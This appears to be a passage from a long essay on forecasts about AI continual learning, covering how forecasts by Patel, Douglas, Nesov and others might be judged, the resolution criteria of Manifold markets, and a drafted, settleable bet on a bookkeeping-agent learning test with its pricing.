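Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks people use "continual learning" for two problems that may be solved years apart. The first is giving AI effectively unlimited memory, with little loss of quality as it fills up. He thinks this is the more likely of the two to be solved in 2026 or 2027. The second, which he calls the "first day on the job" problem, is getting good at the obscure things a particular agent has to deal with. He thinks this would take reinforcement learning aimed at those things, and he gives no date for it.

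He also expects the first products sold as continual learning to change perhaps 1% of a model's weights, or less. Providers keep costs down by running many customers' requests through the same model at once, and they can still do this if each customer has only a small set of extra weights. If he is right, a company could truthfully announce continual learning while its agents still got no better at most parts of a new job.

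The distinction fits the earlier retention example, in which better memory could fix only two of the agent's nine failures. But the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. If so, the gap between Nesov's two problems would be small in most jobs.

Amodei's remarks are mostly about memory. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His case for learning within a long context window, described earlier, comes from the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

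The probability Amodei gave in that interview was for something much broader than learning on the job. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he put 90% on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expects it within a few. Such a country might contain systems that learn very well at work or systems that rarely need to.

### Could anyone judge these forecasts?

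To score a forecast, a judge needs to know which task the AI has to do, what to compare the AI with, and who makes the final decision. None of these forecasters named a particular system, which is reasonable, since nobody knew which company would be first to build an AI that learns on the job.

| Forecast | Task | Comparison | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, taxes | His own firm's return, including chasing invoices | A competent general manager with a week | Patel, by implication |
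| Patel and Kokotajlo, learning | Any white-collar job | A person, after six months in Patel's example | Nobody named |
| Douglas and Bricken, computer use | A return compiled from email, orders and messages | None, and no error rate for "reliable" | Nobody named |
| Douglas, continual learning | None | "Satisfying" | Nobody named |
| Greenblatt, order of events | All AI research, and learning on the job | The best human learners | Nobody named |
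| Nesov, long memory | None | "Little" loss of quality | Nobody named |

Patel's tax forecast is the easiest to judge. He could give the same records to an AI and a manager, and have an accountant check both returns. The forecast still needs a rule for small mistakes, but people could agree on one quickly. But it doesn't test learning, since a capable agent might do the whole return properly the first time. To test learning, he would have to use the same agent the next year and see whether it remembered which of his purchases were business expenses.

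Greenblatt's forecast has no deadline, but it could be proved wrong if AI matched the best human learners while people still did part of AI research. No outcome could disprove Amodei's remark, because however long the problem takes to solve, he can say that it seemed even harder.

Bricken also said on Patel's podcast that he expected companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because collecting data on each task is easy and valuable enough. Patel replied that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Neither claim can be scored, since progress didn't stall.

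### The forecasts due at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, Douglas's forecast about continual learning had less than a month left. It apparently comes from the No Priors podcast, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). He didn't define "satisfying", so anyone judging the forecast has to use someone else's standard. Transformer offers one from Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning. Liu says an AI with human-level learning would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting old memories.

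The public evidence falls well short of that. Continual Learning Bench's best system closes only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reported on 2 December that the models firms use still don't learn continuously from their staff's know-how, and that staff must guide the models repeatedly as if they were new. Devotion sells a remedy for this, so its account is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Patel's experience. In September, a sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) said that a person still edits Patel's interviews, while an agent finds the moments his notes refer to. Advertisers have reason to flatter the agent, so the modest role described here suggests the agent's abilities are still limited.

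Experiments that change a model's weights have made some progress, but on mathematics. The Rio Times describes a November project by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, a larger model did the editing, and the small one didn't learn from any work of its own.

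Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong on any ordinary reading of "solved". He could still argue that long contexts and good notes count as a solution, since his wording doesn't rule that out. An AI company might also have a better unreleased system, and Douglas didn't say whether that would count. Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February and released it only in June.

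The computer-use forecast also looks likely to fail, though there is less evidence for this. According to Patel, Douglas and Bricken expected that by the end of 2026 you could tell an AI "Go do my taxes" and it would search your email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for invoices, ask you about doubtful expenses and submit the return. Patel was skeptical because an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and there was little training data showing people using computers.

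In June 2026, he wrote that computer use was still improving much more slowly than coding and mathematics. Another reason he gave was that Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing the same checkout on its website. So developers have to build copies of websites and applications for practice, which takes a lot of work.

More recently, Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks* reported that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 45.4 on AutomationBench-AA, a test of complete business workflows. Most people probably wouldn't trust an agent with that score to file their tax return unchecked, though the test doesn't include tax returns and other systems may do better. A direct test would give agents the 2025 records of a few dozen people whose accountants have already filed, and count how many returns the agents get right.

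Patel's own forecast for 2026 was that AI companies would probably release something they call continual learning, which is much easier to meet. The start-up Trajectory sells retraining under that name, and according to Inc. Russia, its customers Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the details of contract analysis and business valuation. Trajectory's product also resembles the regular retraining in *AI 2027*. Meta's new models have a feature called Active Memory, which keeps relevant information from one conversation to the next, but it has a different name and may only store notes. The forecast came true if Trajectory, which has 18 employees, counts. If Patel meant the largest AI companies, these two products don't show whether it came true.

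If Douglas's forecast proves wrong, that would be very little evidence about whether Kokotajlo's or Patel's 2025 forecast was closer. Suppose each of their even-odds forecasts meant a constant chance per year. Kokotajlo would then have given a 74% chance that human-like learning would not arrive by the end of 2026, and Patel 87%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should, after a miss by Douglas, put 46% on Kokotajlo's and 54% on Patel's. The actual shift should be even smaller, because Kokotajlo expected most of the acceleration to come in 2028.

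## Prediction markets and bets, and how to word one that can be settled

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens by a certain date. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 40 cents, traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 40%. Every market needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether a forecast or bet came true. On Manifold, anyone can write a question, and people trade in a play currency called mana. At least three of its questions are about continual learning.

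### Three questions on Manifold

| Question | Date | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major breakthrough in continual learning before 2027 | 29 October 2025 | 40% | 12 |
| Top-ten model that learns by changing its weights, before 2028 | 14 December 2025 | 36% | 3 |
| The same question, with stricter criteria | 9 May 2026 | 57% | 12 |
| Significant advance in continual learning during 2026 | 16 June 2026 | – | 248, for a whole list of questions |

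These prices are months old, and some are based on very little trading. Trades on the breakthrough question totaled only 1,258 mana by late October 2025, and Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana.

The Manifold market *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* resolves Yes only if a new idea, rather than scaling, makes general language models better at learning from context. The breakthrough must also be "widely accepted as legitimate", and the public must have access to models that use it, so a paper with a good result isn't enough.

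Nobody can look up whether something is widely accepted. Someone holding Yes could call GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 a breakthrough, someone holding No could attribute them to more training, and an outsider would find it hard to tell who was right.

The rule against scaling causes a different problem. Lambert and Amodei expect longer contexts and more scale to be enough for learning on the job. If they are right, the continual learning objection fails, but the question still resolves No. The question could also resolve Yes because of a model that carries nothing from one task to the next, since the criteria list better handling of long contexts as an example of a qualifying result.

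The question about weights is much more precise. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* covers the ten highest-ranked models on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. One of them must have a public version that stores new information in its weights. The updates must happen automatically during or after each session and build on one another.

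The criteria exclude stored notes, document search and long contexts, so an agent that learned a job perfectly from its own notes would not count. They also don't require anyone's work to improve, so a model that used a small set of extra weights to remember its users' names could be enough for a Yes.

The criteria also exclude slower updates, such as weekly retraining. That rules out the regular retraining in *AI 2027* and probably Patel's sketch for the end of 2027, in which the weights change only after a week of work.

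The original version on Manifold had only three conditions. In January 2026, the question's creator noticed that Google already let customers train LoRA weights for its Gemini 2.5 models, which arguably met those conditions. After consulting the traders, the creator added the rules about automatic and cumulative updates. The creator also clarified that the version that learns need not be the one on LMArena, which makes it slightly easier for the question to resolve Yes.

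The 36% and 57% prices are therefore for two different propositions. The price rose even though most of the changes should have lowered it. This is weak evidence that traders became much more optimistic, because there were only 12 of them, and a few people with large balances can set the price in such a small market. One trader had offered to put 10,000 mana on No at 50%, when all the trading on the question up to May came to about 18,000 mana.

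The title and text of a related Manifold question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, give different deadlines. The title apparently means before 2027 begins, since the listed closing date is 31 December 2026. But the text says "before January 1, 2028", probably copied from the other question. If a qualifying model came out in June 2027, the answer would be No by the title but Yes by the text.

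Three traders had priced this version at 25% on 25 March 2026. If the text governs, it is the same proposition as the one that stood at 57% in May. A trader who could get both prices at once would buy Yes on this version for 25 and No on the other for 43, and collect 100 whatever happened. If the title governs, the trader would lose both bets if a model qualified in 2027. The low price suggests that the traders were going by the title.

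The remaining question is one item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. To count as a significant advance, a model must remember facts or skills over a long period "like a human". It must also avoid the egregious memory errors that agents were making in December 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment with groups of agents.

In June 2026, one trader posted a benchmark as evidence. Another replied that it was unclear how high the rewards and gains, and how low the costs, would have to be, which suggests the benchmark was Continual Learning Bench. The complaint is fair, since that benchmark has no human scores to compare with.

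Resembling a human is also a poor standard for memory. People forget a lot, so an agent that kept six months of corrections word for word would be less like a person but more useful. A model could also remember everything it was told without doing its work any better, like the agent in the retention example that could state 18 corrections but followed only 11.

The list's creator plans to settle all the items around 1 January 2027, using personal judgment where the wording is ambiguous. That has already gone wrong once, on an item about whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would remain free to use. The creator thought it was still free, having forgotten about a paid ChatGPT subscription, and settled the item as No after noticing the mistake. A trader objected that it should have been void, because a model that wasn't free at the start of the year couldn't "remain" free.

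### Other markets and named bets

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, reworded the breakthrough question and gave an 80% chance of a Yes by the end of 2028. In their version, the model learns over weeks from its mistakes and from written feedback, and people widely agree that it generally doesn't repeat those mistakes. To make this measurable, they require at least eight points out of ten on the long-term memory part of a test for AGI proposed by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

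A score is much easier to check than wide agreement. But a model could score eight on memory and still repeat its mistakes at work, and there is no rule for which half of the definition would then decide the outcome.

On another Manifold question, about new designs for language models, a commenter asked whether in-context or continual learning would count. Metaculus, which keeps score for thousands of forecasters according to its *FAQ*, seems to have no question on continual learning. Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's real-money site for long-term predictions, seems to have no bet on it either.

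There is no known real-money bet between named people about learning on the job, although an informal one on a forum would be easy to miss. The closest is Mowshowitz's remark that he would be "inclined" to take the other side of Patel's even-odds bets on taxes by 2028 and learning by 2032. He assumed both dates meant the end of the year and said the learning bet would need more detail. He didn't propose a stake.

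### A bet that could be settled

Disputes over wording occur even when people bet real money. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He then appeared in jackets that only some news organizations called suits. When American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket decided that this was not an invasion, because its definition required an attempt to control territory.

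The draft below is for a bet that an AI agent on sale by the end of 2028 can learn a bookkeeping job about as well as newly hired people do. Its test is a smaller, simulated version of the workplace trial.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Eligible systems | Any AI agent that an ordinary business can buy or download on 31 December 2028. The Yes side names up to two by 31 January 2029. If it names none, the answer is No. |
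| Frozen version | The test uses the version on sale on 31 December 2028. Nobody else may change its model, harness or instructions, but the agent may change its own notes, programs and weights. |
| Task stream | An independent accountant invents 20 firms after 31 December 2028 and keeps them private. Each has its own rules and 240 tasks, ten a day for 24 working days, with easy and hard tasks spread evenly. Supervisors follow one written rule for giving feedback. |
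| Reset control | At each firm, a second copy of the agent does the same tasks. Every night it returns to its original state, including its original weights. |
| Retention delay | On days 1 to 4, the supervisor gives 20 corrections, once each. Each one applies to a new task 28 days later, on days 21 to 24. |
| Human comparison | At each firm, a qualified bookkeeper who is new to its rules does the same tasks without AI. The comparison uses the average of all 20 people. |
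| Threshold | On the last 40 tasks, an agent that keeps its state must make at least 25% fewer errors than its reset copy. Its error rate must be no more than ten percentage points above the people's. It must also follow at least 80% as many of the corrections as the people do. The answer is Yes if either agent meets all three conditions. |
| Judge | A named person with no stake, or a named deputy, settles anything that these clauses leave open. The judge asks what both sides would have expected when they signed. |
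| Deadline | The judge rules by 30 June 2029, and may extend this once by six months. |
| Grounds for voiding | Both sides get their stakes back if the tasks leak, if nobody can complete the test in time, or if the people make as many errors on the last 40 tasks as on the first 40. The same applies if a reset agent gets fewer than 10% of the last 40 tasks wrong, unless the other agent passes. |

The clause on eligible systems doesn't specify how the agent must learn, so the Yes side can win with either Lambert's long contexts or Patel's weight updates. It excludes unreleased systems because outsiders can't test them. It also limits the Yes side to two entries, to reduce the chance of a lucky pass. If each agent had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 64% with 20 agents and about 10% with two.

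Using a published leaderboard would be cheaper, but the bet would then depend on someone else's data. Polymarket used a research institute's maps to settle a market on whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a capture that hadn't happened, and the market resolved Yes. Kalshi, another real-money market, settled a question about the Oscars' audience on preliminary figures that the *New York Times* replaced the next day.

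Published benchmark figures change too. A bet that the notepad system on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reach a normalized reward of 10% on Continual Learning Bench would have lost according to the June paper but won according to the November leaderboard.

Scoring the last 40 tasks at 20 firms gives 800 results for each group. If results within a firm are as alike as guessed earlier (a ρ of 0.05), these carry about as much information as 271 independent results, more than the 232 calculated earlier for the ten-point margin. Luck could still decide a close case, but a bet has to produce a winner, and both sides can allow for luck when they agree on a price.

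Hiring people for the human comparison is the most expensive part of the test. If each task takes half an hour and a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour, paying 20 people for 120 hours each would cost $72,000 in total. That is far too much for a $1,000 bet between friends. The friends could share the cost with other bettors, find a sponsor, or drop the human comparison and bet only on whether the agent learns.

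The threshold also matters because learning may arrive gradually. Patel wrote in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that he expects a broken early version of continual learning before one that learns like a person. Two people could disagree about whether the broken version counts, but they can check whether it makes 25% fewer errors.

No wording covers every case, so a bet needs a judge. Kalshi leaves the decision to a staff member. Polymarket holds a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, and the losing voters forfeit money to the winners. This usually works, but it rewards people for guessing how others will vote. In one case, a group of traders pushed through a Yes on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine, even though the deal hadn't been completed. For a bet between two people, one sensible person whom both trust is probably enough.

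Voiding the bet should be rare and hard for either side to force. The 10% rule covers the case where the reset agent is already so good that experience can hardly help. Such an agent might well replace a bookkeeper, but the bet is about whether agents learn on the job.

### Two agents that separate the wordings

Suppose the 20 people, on average, get 22% of the last 40 tasks wrong and follow 17 of the 20 corrections. Two agents run on models in LMArena's top ten. One has fixed weights and excellent notes. The other changes its weights after every session and remembers its users' names, but doesn't get better at the work.

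| | Agent with excellent notes | Agent that changes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, state wiped every night | 40% | 40% |
| Errors, state kept | 24% | 41% |
| Corrections followed after 28 days | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Result under the draft bet | Yes | No |
| Result under Manifold's question about weights | No | Yes |

The agent with notes makes 40% fewer errors than its reset copy. Its error rate is two percentage points higher than the people's, and it follows 94% as many corrections as they do, so it meets all three conditions. The other agent meets none of them.

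The two wordings give opposite results for both agents. The draft is better for finding out whether an employer could train an agent like a new hire, and Manifold's question is better for finding out whether AI companies will sell models that keep changing their own weights. Neither result would settle Patel's claim about any white-collar job, because the draft covers only bookkeeping.

### What the contract should cost

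Suppose one person gives Yes a 50% chance and another gives it 25%. The 50% matches Kokotajlo's forecast for the end of 2028. The 25% is an assumption, but it is close to the 28% or so that Patel's original even odds on 2032 would imply for the end of 2028 if the chance were the same every year. Both men were forecasting something broader than this draft, so they would have to choose new probabilities before betting on it.

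They could trade a contract that pays one dollar on a Yes, at the midpoint of 37.5 cents.

- The buyer pays 37.5 cents and expects 0.50 × $1 = 50 cents back, a gain of 12.5 cents.
- The seller puts up the other 62.5 cents and gets the whole dollar if the answer is No. The seller expects 0.75 × $1 = 75 cents back, which is also a gain of 12.5 cents.

Any price between 25 and 50 cents gives both of them an expected gain by their own estimates, and the midpoint, 37.5 cents, splits it equally. Those estimates can't both be right. If the true chance is 40%, the buyer gains 2.5 cents on average at the midpoint price and the seller loses 2.5.

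The bet also ties up their money. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, an evaluation of the Long Bets site, counts the stock market return a stake could have earned as a cost of betting. If the two sign in January 2027 and could otherwise earn 5% a year, waiting two and a half years reduces the buyer's expected gain to about 6.8 cents in today's money and the seller's to 3.9. If the wait were longer than about 3.7 years, the seller would expect to lose money. A bet that settled in 2032 would therefore need to pay interest on the stakes.

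A bettor may also worry that the other side has inside information. *Mantic Monday* describes a trader who got 22 of 23 Polymarket questions about Google searches right and was almost certainly a Google insider. An employee of an AI company could have a similar advantage in a bet about next year's agents, so both sides should disclose where they work.

### Why people who expect upheaval may decline

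The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. Many people who expect AI to learn on the job soon also expect enormous changes around the same time. Kokotajlo thinks AI will learn on the job after AI research is automated. Mowshowitz says if an AI can do Patel's taxes in 2028, 2029 and 2030 "look pretty weird". Ren and Khoja write that humans may not be around for long to benefit from superhuman science.

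Suppose the buyer thinks a dollar won in such a world would be worth only half as much to her as a dollar today. Money might matter less if machines made most things cheap, or she might doubt that anyone would still enforce the bet. The contract is then worth 0.50 × 50 = 25 cents to her, less than the 37.5 cents she would pay. She should decline whenever she values a dollar from winning at less than 75 cents today, even though she thinks Yes has a 50% chance.

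Her refusal is therefore only weak evidence that she doesn't believe her own forecast. But the excuse doesn't work for someone who expects AI to take her job and money to keep its value. She has an extra reason to buy, because the bet would pay her when she most needed the money.

One solution is for the skeptic, who is the seller, to pay the buyer 62.5 cents now. If the answer is Yes, the buyer keeps it, and if it is No, she pays back a dollar. Leaving interest aside, each side wins or loses the same amount as before, but the buyer can spend her winnings before any upheaval. The seller now has to trust her to repay, so they may need a written contract or some collateral.
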